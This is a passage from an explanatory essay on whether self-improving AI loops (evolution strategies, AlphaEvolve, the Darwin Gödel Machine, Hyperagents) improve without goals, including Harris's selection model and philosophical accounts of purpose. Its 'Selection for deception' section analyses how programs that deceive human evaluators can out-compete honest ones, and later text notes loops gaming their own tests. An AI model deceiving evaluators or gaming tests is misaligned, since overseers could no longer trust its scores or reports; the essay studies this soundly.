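In the loops described so far, the edits don't get better at finding improvements. Evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1970s, change this by letting each variant carry its own mutation size. *Evolutionary Computation in High Energy Physics* (2008) credits the idea to I. Rechenberg and H.-P. Schwefel and calls it "evolution of evolution".

Each variant consists of a solution, which is a list of numbers such as the settings of a program, and one or more mutation sizes. *Epigenetic opportunities for Evolutionary Computation* (2021) gives the order of events. The loop first alters the mutation size that the offspring has inherited, and then uses the new size to alter the solution. For a single setting y with mutation size σ, *Hybridization of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2013) gives the rule

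y′ = y + σ′ × N(0,1)

where σ′ is the altered mutation size and N(0,1) is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, which falls between −1 and 1 about two-thirds of the time. The loop then scores the offspring and keeps the best of them as the next parents.

Suppose a sorting program has a setting that works best at 20 but is currently 100. Offspring with a mutation size of 1 will have settings close to 99 or 101. Some offspring with a mutation size of 30 will land near 70 and score better. The loop keeps them, and they pass their large mutation size on to their own offspring. Once the setting is close to 20, large changes usually overshoot. Offspring that inherited a smaller mutation size then score best, so the changes become finer.

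The fitness function never scores the mutation size. Two variants with the same setting but different mutation sizes get the same score and differ only in the offspring they tend to produce. *Hybridization of Evolutionary Algorithms* treats this kind of hidden difference as a precondition for self-adaptation. A mutation size spreads because it helped produce the solutions the loop kept, much as program length increased in the earlier example.

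The rule for altering the mutation size can be very simple. *Self-adaptation in non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms on Discrete Problems with Unknown Structure* (2020) studies a rule that multiplies the parent's mutation parameter by a number above 1 with a fixed probability, and otherwise by a number below 1. The rule does not depend on whether the last change helped, but the paper proves that it is still sufficient for the problems considered. The paper acknowledges that replacing one parameter with three may seem counterproductive, since someone now has to choose the two multipliers and the probability.

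The loop gets better at making the next gain, as recursive self-improvement requires, and it does so without foresight. But the mutation size is the only part of the loop that improves, and the rule that changes it stays as the designer wrote it. The variants also don't run the loop, so they don't meet the requirement that the program from one round can run the next.

According to *Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), the most widely used method of this family estimates which directions have been productive and makes changes in those directions. It no longer leaves the mutation sizes to evolution. Its changes are less random than ordinary mutations, but it needs only a record of past results and some arithmetic.

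### Blind and directed changes

Salib expected external selection to improve AI less reliably than deliberate research. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares blind and directed improvement in a mathematical model. In its example, the environment changes so that the best policy is to choose a certain action 60% of the time instead of 40%. Only one individual in 10,000 already follows the new policy. Lo and Zhao count how many generations the population needs to eliminate 99% of the growth loss caused by the old policy.

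With selection alone, this takes about 145 generations, because the rare individuals with the right behaviour must first become common. If the others can also learn, closing a tenth of the gap in each generation and passing the result on, it takes 22. If each generation also tries one variant that closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half, it takes about six. With ten variants per generation, it takes about four.

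The comparison makes blind selection look especially slow because Lo and Zhao leave mutation out of their model. Selection can spread the right behaviour but never create it, so a population without it would never adapt. The model also assumes that learning and the new variants always move in the right direction. The numbers therefore measure how much well-aimed changes help, not how often a real AI system would make them.

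Lo and Zhao call the fastest process "agent-directed" evolution because the agent chooses how many variants to try. But their agent needs no information about which behaviour is best. It produces variants, and an external evaluator picks the best one. An improvement loop with a good variation operator would fit the same equations, so the extra speed doesn't depend on the agent wanting to adapt. The evaluator sets the target, so if the target is wrong, trying more variants gets the agent to the wrong target sooner.

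### AIs that design their descendants

A language model that rewrites a program can change far more than a random edit would, and the result may have little in common with the original. Harris's 2026 paper adapts the theory of natural selection to this situation. In his model, each AI program designs its own descendants, and people decide how much computing power to give them.

Harris represents the designs by a table of probabilities, Q, in which Q_nm is the probability that program m produces program n as its successor. The fitness f_m is the amount of computing power that people allocate to the descendants of program m. They might base it on how well the program does other work, or on their own judgment after talking to it. If y_m(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, then

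y_n(t+1) = Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m(t)

People control f but not Q. They can refuse to run a successor, but they cannot choose what the program designs.

Harris models the programs as a tree that starts from a single ancestor and never returns to an earlier design, because there are so many possible programs. The number of different programs that would fit into one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. Nearly all of them would crash or run forever, but he expects a large number could design successors. In biology, by contrast, mutations are usually small and later mutations can reverse them, so a population can settle into a stable mixture of types.

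Fitness does not have to increase in this model. Suppose each AI designs exactly one successor, and each successor passes one test fewer than its parent. Every program in a given generation has the same score, so the variance is zero and selection contributes nothing. The decline comes entirely from the designs. People can stop running the programs, but they have no better branch to choose. Harris admits that it seems strange for an AI to design something worse than itself, but notes that a temporary decline might be necessary for later success.

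### Long-run success

To find out which programs succeed, we therefore have to look further ahead than their own scores. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) explains that the Price equation describes the change in an average over one generation, and that predicting the next change requires the full distribution of types. So we need a separate measure of long-run growth.

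Harris uses what he calls the lineage exponent. Give one unit of program n to the model and let Z_n(s) be the total amount of its descendants after s generations. The lineage exponent is

g_n = lim Z_n(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

Over the long run, the average factor by which a line of descent grows per generation is the geometric mean, across generations, of its descendants' average fitness.

Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, A's line has grown by a factor of 3 and B's by a factor of 512. Their lineage exponents are 1 and 2, so B's descendants take over even though A started with the higher fitness. If fitness alternates between high and low for ever longer periods, the average may never converge to a limit, in which case Harris uses upper and lower limits.

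A descendant cannot have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestor, because the descendant's lineage is part of the ancestor's. When all the exponents exist, evolution works by elimination, since any branch whose exponent is lower than the original program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population, however well it is doing now.

B's line grows because its descendants score well, even if B contains no information about them. Selection can therefore favour programs that are good at designing successors, even if no program calculates its lineage exponent or plans for its distant descendants.

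### Locked copies

Harris then looks for conditions under which fitness must rise. He first assumes that at least a fixed fraction η of each program's successors score as well as it does. This prevents a permanent collapse, but the guarantee is weak. If η is 0.1 and the highest reachable fitness is 10, the long-run geometric mean is only guaranteed to be at least 1. Average fitness may also keep rising and falling.

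A stronger condition, which he calls η-locking, does guarantee improvement. Every program must produce a locked copy of itself with probability at least η. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies. If fitness has a finite upper limit, the average fitness of the population then converges to the highest value the tree can reach.

The proof compares growth rates. Suppose η is 0.1, the limit is 10, and we track the locked copies with a fitness above 9.5. Programs with a fitness of 9.5 or less grow by a factor of at most 9.5 per generation. Unlocked programs with a higher fitness lose at least a tenth of their offspring to the locked group, so the number left outside it grows by a factor of at most 9. A locked line with a fitness of 9.8 grows faster than either, and over 100 generations it grows about 22 times as much as a line with a growth factor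 of 9.5. In the long run the locked copies above 9.5 take over, and the same reasoning applies to any threshold closer to 10.

Locking, like keeping an unchanged copy of the best sorting program, prevents a bad design from destroying a good one. However, the theorem's guarantee covers only the highest fitness that can arise from the original program, which may be far below what some other program could achieve. The theorem also doesn't limit the time needed, so the population could take a very long time to reach that fitness.

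If fitness has no upper limit, locking doesn't ensure that most programs are good. A new program may score so highly that its offspring outnumber all the older locked copies. If most of those offspring fail, much of the population will score badly, and this can happen repeatedly.

Even with a limit, a high average score may not be enough for safety. Under the theorem, a small and shrinking share of the population can still score badly. Harris points out that if a single program with zero fitness could cause a catastrophe, the expected result might be disastrous even if nearly all the others scored close to the maximum.

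### Selection for deception

People may also give computing power to programs for the wrong reasons. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of two contributions, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate them:

f = f_C + f_D

He assumes that a program can have any combination of the two and that its successors inherit them independently. He proves that both contributions converge to their highest reachable values if η-locking holds and fitness has a limit.

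Suppose capability can contribute up to 8 and deception up to 3. A program can reach the highest possible fitness, 11, only by maximizing both. An honest program with full capability has a fitness of 8, so it would lose even to a less capable program that scores 7 for capability and 3 for deception. The honest program would fall behind a program with a fitness of 11 by a factor of more than 500 in 20 generations.

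In this proof, deception means anything that makes evaluators rate a program above its real capability. It spreads because evaluators reward it, so the proof doesn't require the program to intend to deceive anyone. Harris suggests basing fitness on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment. Programs could still evolve to score well without doing the task properly, but selection would no longer favour deceiving human evaluators.

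The result depends on deception increasing fitness. If evaluators caught deceptive programs often enough and withdrew their computing power, deception would reduce fitness and selection would work against it. Harris's assumption of independence may also be wrong. A more capable program might be better at deceiving people, or the effort spent on deception might leave it less able to do useful work.

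### Leaving intentions out

Harris chooses not to describe his programs as trying to produce good successors, though this would be a natural way to describe programs that design their own. He accepts that it can be useful to treat a machine as if it had intentions, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed, but he considers this unhelpful here. A program's designs depend on its code and on the instructions that the computer can carry out, including any random numbers it generates. The model needs only the probabilities in Q.

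Harris chooses to leave goals out of the model, but doesn't argue that self-improving programs have none. Suppose one program wants its successors to be faster, while another produces the same successors with the same probabilities and wants nothing. If people give both the same computing power, their lines of descent will have the same future in the model. The theorems therefore hold whether or not the programs have desires.

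The model can also represent an AI that refuses to improve itself, as Salib expects many to do. If it designs no successor at all, its fitness is zero and its line ends. If it passes on only exact copies, it behaves like a locked copy and can spread as long as it scores well. Its reasons for refusing affect the outcome only by changing which successors it produces and what score it receives.

But Harris leaves out some of the situations where goals might matter most. His programs cannot communicate, form alliances, or change their designs after observing other AIs or the people who evaluate them. They also cannot combine code from different branches, as human programmers often do. Describing an AI that studied its evaluators and designed its successors to suit them would require a more complicated model, in which people's decisions and the AI's designs affected each other.

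## Do today's self-improving programs work this way?

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes a large test that Google researchers ran in 2019. They started an improvement loop with empty programs and used random edits and a score to search for machine learning algorithms, which are programs that learn from examples. The best-known systems of 2025 and 2026 still produce variants, score them and keep some, but a language model now writes the variants. In some of these systems, the variants then write the next ones.

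### AutoML-Zero

Each candidate program in AutoML-Zero has three parts. One sets up a small memory, one uses the memory to make a prediction about an example, and one changes the memory after the program receives the right answer. The researchers supplied 65 basic operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. They chose operations that people typically learn by high school and excluded derivatives and all machine-learning concepts.

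The loop usually keeps a population of 100 to 1,000 programs. In each cycle it picks ten at random, copies the one with the best score, usually changes the copy, and deletes the oldest program in the population. A change can add or remove an instruction, replace all the instructions in one part with random ones, or alter a single detail, such as a number. The score is the program's median accuracy on a set of small tasks, such as telling apart pictures of two kinds of object.

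Good programs are extremely rare in this search. Fitting a straight-line relationship to data is one of the easiest tasks in machine learning, but only about one random program in 10 million did it better than a standard method, even after the researchers had simplified the search. For some other simple tasks, the figure was as low as one in 10^12. A processor core testing 10,000 programs a second would need more than three years to test that many, so the researchers ran their larger searches on hundreds or thousands of cores, generally for five days.

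Selection made the search more efficient. The loop found acceptable programs five times as often as random search did on the straight-line task. Its advantage grew as the tasks became harder, and random search found nothing once the relationship was no longer linear.

Real and colleagues tested whether the loop could find a method that people already knew. They used a small neural network to label some data and scored each program on how closely it reproduced those labels. With only one network to copy, the evolved program stored that network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. With 100 networks, each with different weights, one stored set no longer worked, and the loop produced backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to change each weight to reduce a network's error. The researchers had made this easier by allowing only the operations that a two-layer network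 needs.

They later removed that restriction and used real images. The best evolved algorithm told pairs of image classes apart with 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer neural network. It used several techniques that researchers already knew, although nobody had put them in the list of operations. The loop also adapted its programs to the task. When it had only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs produced programs that add random noise while they learn, which helps prevent them from memorising the examples. None of the 30 runs with 800 examples did.

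AutoML-Zero strongly supports the first two steps of the argument for self-improvement without wanting. Scores rose a long way from nothing, and the variation operator changed programs at random. People still chose the operations, the three-part structure and the tasks in advance. The paper doesn't support the third step, because it explicitly drops the requirement that programs improve themselves.

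### AlphaEvolve

A loop that needs 10^12 tries is useless when each try takes an hour. Programmers used to reduce the number of tries by hand-writing better variation operators, but Novikov, Vũ and colleagues point out in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that these operators are hard to design and may miss important features of the problem. Language models offered an alternative because they have already learned from a lot of working code. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the idea to the system Evolution through Large Models, which used language models as "intelligent mutation operators".

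Users of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve supply a starting program, mark the blocks of code that the system may change, and write a function that scores the result. The system then repeats four steps.

1. It draws a parent program from a database, along with some other programs that did well.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt that asks a language model for an improvement.
3. The language model replies with edits, each giving a passage of code to find and the new code to put in its place.
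4. The system applies the edits, runs the scoring function on the new program, and stores the program with its score.

The database is designed to keep a variety of programs as well as the best ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to mathematical problems, calls the scoring function the "fitness function" and compares the loop to natural selection.

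The edits are very different from random mutations, which come with no diagnosis of the program's weaknesses. In one example, the model is prompted to act as an expert software developer and suggest a new idea for improving a program that classifies images. It replies that the current neural network is simple, with only three blocks. It recommends a larger network that can learn more complex features, and a change to the training method to keep the network from fitting the training images too closely. It then writes the code for both changes.

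This makes each try far more productive. FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, used smaller language models and needed millions of suggestions to evolve up to 20 lines of code. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines with thousands of suggestions. But selection still contributes. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time, instead of the best programs so far, the results were clearly worse. The results were also worse when they used only a small language model or left background information out of the prompt.

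Google has used the results in its own computing, including an evolved formula for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine can run out of processor capacity while it still has memory to spare, or the reverse, and the unused part is wasted. The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources across all its data centres. It is only a few lines long, and engineers preferred it to a neural network partly because they could read and debug it.

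Another evolved program divides large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips. It made this operation 23% faster on average and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's language model, by 1%. Gemini models also write AlphaEvolve's edits, so the system has slightly sped up the process that produces its own variation operator. This falls short of step 3 because a model that takes less time to train doesn't necessarily write better edits, and people decide when to train the next one.

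Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, reports that the company now regularly uses the system to help design its next generation of AI chips. The update also describes a new method for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory, which took two days to find, whereas similar work had taken people months. These are the company's claims about its own product, but it can at least measure savings in computer time easily.

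Counting only the days of automated search can also leave out the human work done beforehand. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would best guide AlphaEvolve toward valid solutions.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to satisfying step 3, because the programs it evolves can themselves write code. It uses a test where the original Gödel machine required a proof. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) began with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files, including its own code.

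In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent analyses the logs of its attempts at programming tasks and proposes a feature that would help. It then receives this proposal as a job and carries it out on a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has. Even a low-scoring agent has some chance. The researchers set these rules in advance. They also fixed the tests and the underlying language model, which was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all the self-editing. The loop therefore changes an agent's tools, prompts and working methods, but not its language model.

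After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks taken from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, up from 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score on the full set rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human programmer might well have suggested some of the changes. One let agents view a few lines of a file at a time instead of the whole file, and another had them try a task several times and then use a language model to choose the best attempt.

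Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. In one version, the first agent wrote all the edits, however good its descendants became. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. Another version had no archive, so each new agent had to build on the most recent one that could still edit code. One bad change then made later improvements harder. The full system did better than both on each set of tasks.

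The archive helped because two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents but went on to have better descendants. Harris's theory describes this situation, in which a program's own score can be a poor guide to the long-run success of its line. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that accounts for this by guiding its search with a measure based on a clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

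The SWE-bench scores may not measure coding ability accurately. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after finding faulty test cases that rejected correct solutions. The 2025 paper also notes that language models had probably seen SWE-bench tasks during training. The first and last agents used the same language model and faced the same kind of tests, so neither problem easily explains the rise from 20.0% to 50.0%, though some of the gain could come from adapting to the quirks of those tests.

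Results on other tests suggest that much of the gain is real. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a test it had not evolved on, about twice the first agent's 14.2%. The changes also worked with other language models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5%.

This took only 80 new agents, whereas AutoML-Zero tested a huge number of programs. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and each agent takes far more resources to produce and test. A single run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks. Still, random edits to a coding agent's files would be unlikely to achieve much in 80 attempts.

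### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that editing an agent is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at editing itself. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, would not have this effect. The machine also uses a fixed procedure, which people wrote for programming tasks, to decide what each agent should change next.

Two of the same researchers, Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, helped remove this restriction in a later project at Meta. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an editable program that contains two agents. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites the whole program, including itself. The meta agent is instructed to modify any part of the code, and it starts with access to that code, the results of earlier versions, and the number of rounds left. The archive works much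 as before, and in the main experiments people still fixed the language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents.

The score on the full set of Polyglot programming tasks rose from 0.084 to 0.267, where 1 would mean solving every task. This is similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's result, although the new system was not designed specifically for programming.

The researchers then tried two other tasks in a single run: predicting whether AI conferences had accepted or rejected a research paper, and writing a reward function to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised by writing rewards for walking forward, and the final test was to write one that would get the robot's body as high as possible. The scores below come from tests the agents had not practised on, and each is the median of five runs.

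| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with an unchanging meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper decisions makes the improvement look larger than it was. The starting agent scored 0.0 because it gave its answers in the wrong format, not because the language model couldn't judge papers. If the test had equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5. A better comparison is an existing human-written reviewing program, which scored 0.630.

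On the robot task, hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that taught the robot to jump, while the hand-adapted version of the Darwin Gödel Machine often wrote rewards that only made the robot stand tall. But the overall difference between the two systems was not statistically significant on either task. The results show that an editable meta agent can do about as well as a procedure adapted by hand, but not that it does better.

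The researchers next tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving other agents. They used a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level math problems, and kept each meta agent fixed while it produced up to 50 new task agents. They measured the meta agent's skill by how much the best of these improved on the initial task agent. With the original meta agent, the median score started and ended at 0.0. Meta agents that had evolved on papers and robots in the earlier runs produced substantially better graders. In a further test, the researchers found that nearly all of this benefit came from the meta agent, not the task agent that came with it.

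This is some of the best evidence so far that software can get "better at getting better", which Yampolskiy called purely theoretical in 2015. The evolved meta agents had acquired methods that could help with many tasks, such as keeping a memory between rounds and tracking how earlier versions performed. Part of the benefit may be less impressive, because the first grader also scored 0.0 due to its answer format, and a meta agent that had learned to fix formats would have an immediate advantage. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown improvement that is unlimited or speeds itself up.

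### ASI-Evolve and AIDE²

Two other systems from 2026 apply the same approach to AI research. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a loop that proposes and tests designs for AI models and other parts of AI development. The system adds a structured store of knowledge for the search to draw on and an analyser to help it learn from its results. The paper reports that the store helps the system start quickly and that the store and analyser together keep it improving. It also reports useful model designs for predicting how drugs interact with their targets in the body. The paper predicts that scientists will spend more time defining problems and less time carrying out the work, so people would still choose what the loop should achieve.

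AIDE² comes from Weco, a company that builds AI research agents. Weco's earlier agent, AIDE, improves machine learning programs by testing many versions and building on the promising ones. According to AI Engineer, a site for software engineers, AIDE² adds an outer loop that rewrites the agent's code and keeps the versions that get better results from a fixed amount of testing. *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026), from the newsletter The Innermost Loop, reports that the outer loop judged each version by a score the agent could not see.

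Noqta (2026) reports that Weco announced the system in July 2026 as the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement. According to Noqta, the system rewrote its agent without human help and eventually beat a version that experts had tuned for two years. These are secondhand accounts of a company's claims, so they are weaker evidence than the published experiments on hyperagents. Whether the system is recursive also depends on what happened to its outer loop. If the outer loop stayed the same throughout, it would be improving an improver, which is more than a genetic algorithm usually does, but step 3 requires the improved agent to take over the rewriting.

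### How much these systems have shown

Researchers call many kinds of system self-improving. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that the field uses the same terms for very different ambitions. A program that revises its own answer to a question and a program that does AI research may both be called "self-evolving", for example. The survey therefore sorts systems by what they improve and by how much of the work people still do.

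In September 2026, Wu, Xu and colleagues released a survey with the same main title, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They warn that repeating an optimisation many times is not enough for recursive improvement. They conclude that existing systems can keep useful changes and that some, in limited settings, have improved the way they produce later ones. They do not find that anyone has shown unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement. The survey has not yet been peer reviewed, but its conclusion fits the experiments on hyperagents.

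Wu and colleagues identify the quality of feedback as one obstacle. A coding agent can run a program and check whether it passes a test, but few useful tasks have such a quick and clear measure of success. Another obstacle is that changes interact, so two edits that each help alone may do harm together. Wu and colleagues also call for more independent checks, since a loop can appear to improve when it has only adapted to its own tests.

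This supports a modest version of step 3. A program produced by an improvement loop can run part of the next round better than its ancestor did. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents, however, people still supplied the language model, the tests and most of the selection rules. The evolved programs took over producing the variations, which affects how we should judge step 2.

### Step 2 with a language model

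According to step 2, neither producing variants nor selecting among them requires a desire. A sceptic could read AutoML-Zero's variation operator line by line and find only random choices. Such an inspection is much harder with a language model, because its behaviour depends on a vast number of learned parameters. Step 2 therefore most needs a new defence for systems that use language models, which are also the systems that best satisfy step 3.

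The instructions to the model also often refer to aims. AlphaEvolve's example prompt includes an instruction to improve the code. The Darwin Gödel Machine has an agent study its failures and propose a remedy. Zhang and colleagues describe a meta agent that proposes changes intended to improve future performance, perhaps many generations later. Taken literally, this description resembles the first step of Omohundro's argument, in which a system looks ahead and chooses what it believes will serve its goal.

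A defender of step 2 can reply that the loop has not changed. It still tests each edit afterwards, and would keep a good one whether it came from a language model or a random number generator. Harris's model makes no distinction between such sources either. On this view, a language model is just a better source of variants, as a large mutation size was when a setting was far from its best value.

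But this reply addresses only what selection requires, and step 2 is also about what it takes to produce the variants. Random typing would not produce a better file editor within 80 attempts. The useful edits in these systems come from something that can trace a failed test to its cause and choose a suitable repair. When a human engineer does this day after day, we usually take it as a sign that she wants the program to work.

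We don't always have to draw the same conclusion about software. A translation program can turn a plea for help into French without wanting any help. A language model might likewise write a good repair because repairs usually follow descriptions of faults in the text it learned from. The word "improve" in its prompt would then reflect the aims of the people who wrote the prompt. However, a meta agent that records past attempts and uses them to plan the next one does more than translate a sentence, and it is less obvious that we can explain its behaviour without attributing some kind of aim to it.

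The experiments so far were not designed to settle this. They compare larger language models with smaller ones, and systems that have an archive with systems that don't. A better score from a larger model could mean it is more skilful, that it pursues the task more persistently, or both. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change how strongly a model pursues an improvement without changing how well it can program. They would first have to agree on what counts as pursuing an improvement.

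## Is an improvement loop goal-directed, judged by its behaviour?

One way to decide whether something is pursuing a goal is to watch what it does and ignore what it is made of. Since the 1940s, philosophers, engineers and computer scientists have proposed several definitions of this kind, and we can compare them by applying each to three systems. The first is an improvement loop that evolves sorting programs, scores them by how many of ten tests they pass, and keeps an unchanged copy of the best. The second is a thermostat set to 20°C, and the third is a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Few people would say the ball is trying to get anywhere, so a definition that includes it may be too broad to tell us much about the loop.

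### Purpose as negative feedback

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short and influential essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). The essay calls behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, such as hitting a target.

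In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow pointed out that a machine can serve a purpose without behaving purposefully. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock isn't moving towards any final state. A gun can hit a target, but it can just as easily fire at random. A target-seeking torpedo is different because signals from the target keep correcting its course. This is negative feedback, in which the machine responds to the gap between its present state and the goal by reducing it.

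A thermostat fits this description, since it turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The ball doesn't, because Rosenblueth and colleagues count behaviour as purposeful only if the object supplies the energy for it, and gravity moves the ball.

The loop is harder to classify. A simple loop never uses the number of failed tests to decide what to change, though that number looks like a gap between the present state and a goal. It compares the programs with one another, and its random edits are the same whether the best program fails nine tests or one. Falk (1981), in *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution*, defends negative feedback as an account of purpose but denies that evolution is a negative feedback system. Unlike biological evolution, a loop that counts passed tests has a perfect score to reach. Loops that use language models come closer to the torpedo. AlphaEvolve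 puts earlier scores into its prompts, and agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine read the logs of their own attempts, so a failure can directly influence the next change.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also distinguish predictive from non-predictive feedback. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba just follows the source it reacts to. A simple loop is like the amoeba because it responds only to scores it already has. The system in Omohundro's argument is more like the cat because it works out in advance how a change to its own code would serve its goal.

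The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised the essay in 1950. Matthew Tugby's 2024 book *Teleology* describes two of his counterexamples. A pendulum disturbed by a gust swings back to its lowest point, although it doesn't seem to have a purpose. People can also search for something that doesn't exist, and then no signals from the goal can guide them.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. According to Tugby, they seemed willing to call a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel goal-directed. Accepting those cases makes the pendulum less of a problem, but it also weakens the claim that the loop has a purpose, because a compass needle would have one too.

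### Persistence and plasticity

Sommerhoff (1950) and the philosopher Ernest Nagel (1961) looked for a more precise description of the behaviour that torpedoes and animals share. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) explains the two features this tradition relies on. A system is plastic if it can reach the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if, within some range, it corrects for disturbances that would otherwise prevent that outcome. A falcon can catch prey from anywhere in a field (plasticity) and changes course when the prey moves (persistence).

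We can test the loop for persistence by deleting its best programs. Suppose they pass eight tests and the best remaining programs pass six. If one random edit in fifty makes a program pass one more test, as in the earlier example, most batches of 100 edited copies will contain an improvement, so the loop will usually produce a program that passes eight tests again within a few rounds. The new program may use a different sorting method from the deleted one, which makes the loop plastic as well.

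The loop doesn't always recover. If helpful edits are much rarer than that, it may never get back to eight, and if we delete the whole population, there is nothing left to copy. A loop that accepts only improvements can also get stuck, like a ball in a dip on the side of a bowl. This happens when every available edit makes the program worse, even if a very different program would pass all ten tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine can sometimes get unstuck because its archive lets low-scoring agents become parents.

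The thermostat passes a similar test when someone opens a window and the heating comes on. But the ball also passes, since it rolls back to the bottom of the bowl after a push. So if we want to say that the ball has no goal, recovering from a disturbance can't be enough to show that something has one.

Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring the parts of the system to be independent of one another. His example was a steam engine with a governor, a pair of spinning arms that controls the supply of steam. If we disconnect the governor, the engine can run at any speed regardless of what the arms are doing, so the two work together only because someone connected them. But the laws of motion make the force that returns a ball to the bottom of a bowl depend on the ball's position, and we can't disconnect the force from the position.

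The improvement loop seems to meet Nagel's condition. If we disconnect the scoring from the copying, a program that passes eight tests can leave any number of copies, including none. The programs improve only because the code connects the scoring to the copying. On this version of the account, the loop and the thermostat are goal-directed, but the ball isn't.

We could also accept the ball as a very weak case of goal-directedness. Nagel thought that systems could be more or less goal-directed, depending on the range of disturbances they could overcome. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, treat persistence and plasticity as the signature features of goal-directed systems. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) takes the same two features from Nagel and states that goal-directedness "requires no intentionality". On this view, the loop could be much more goal-directed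 than the ball without thinking about sorting.

### Goals that are never reached

Taylor's other counterexample, the search for something that doesn't exist, is also a problem for persistence and plasticity. Suppose one of our ten tests contains a typing error, so no program can pass it. The loop reaches nine and stays there. Its behaviour would look the same whether its goal was ten or nine, so we couldn't tell from behaviour alone whether it was still directed towards ten.

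We also can't tell from the scores whether the loop is directed towards sorting, because a program that has stored the right answers to the ten tests scores as well as one that can sort any list. Tugby describes a similar puzzle from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches at an empty mousehole. We can't tell from the crouching whether the cat is after a mouse or a bird.

An obvious solution is to ask what would have happened in other circumstances. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased it. If we had corrected the typing error, programs that passed all ten tests would have spread. But if we had written an eleventh test and left it out of the score, passing it would not have helped a program spread. This suggests that the loop is directed towards a high score on the ten tests, and towards sorting only to the extent that the tests require it.

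This solution has problems when applied to animals. In *Teleology*, Tugby considers a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at a door. If someone opened the door, the dog might feel the bitter cold outside and decide to stay, although its goal had been to get out. We could specify that the dog would leave if its goal stayed the same, but then we would be using goals to define goals. Tugby also asks what makes it true that the dog would leave. If the answer is that the dog wants to get out, the definition hasn't explained goals in terms of anything simpler.

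The loop avoids both difficulties. It can't change its mind when a better program appears, and a stored formula and a copying rule fully explain what it would do. So the behavioural definition works better for the loop than for the dog, even though the dog much more clearly has a goal. Some philosophers conclude that a goal also requires an inner representation of the outcome, or the right history of selection.

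### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's account depends on which description of a system is useful. As Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) summarise it in *Agents and Devices*, we can take the physical stance and explain a system by its mechanism, or the intentional stance and explain it by its beliefs and goals. People usually find the physical stance more helpful for planets and the intentional stance for animals.

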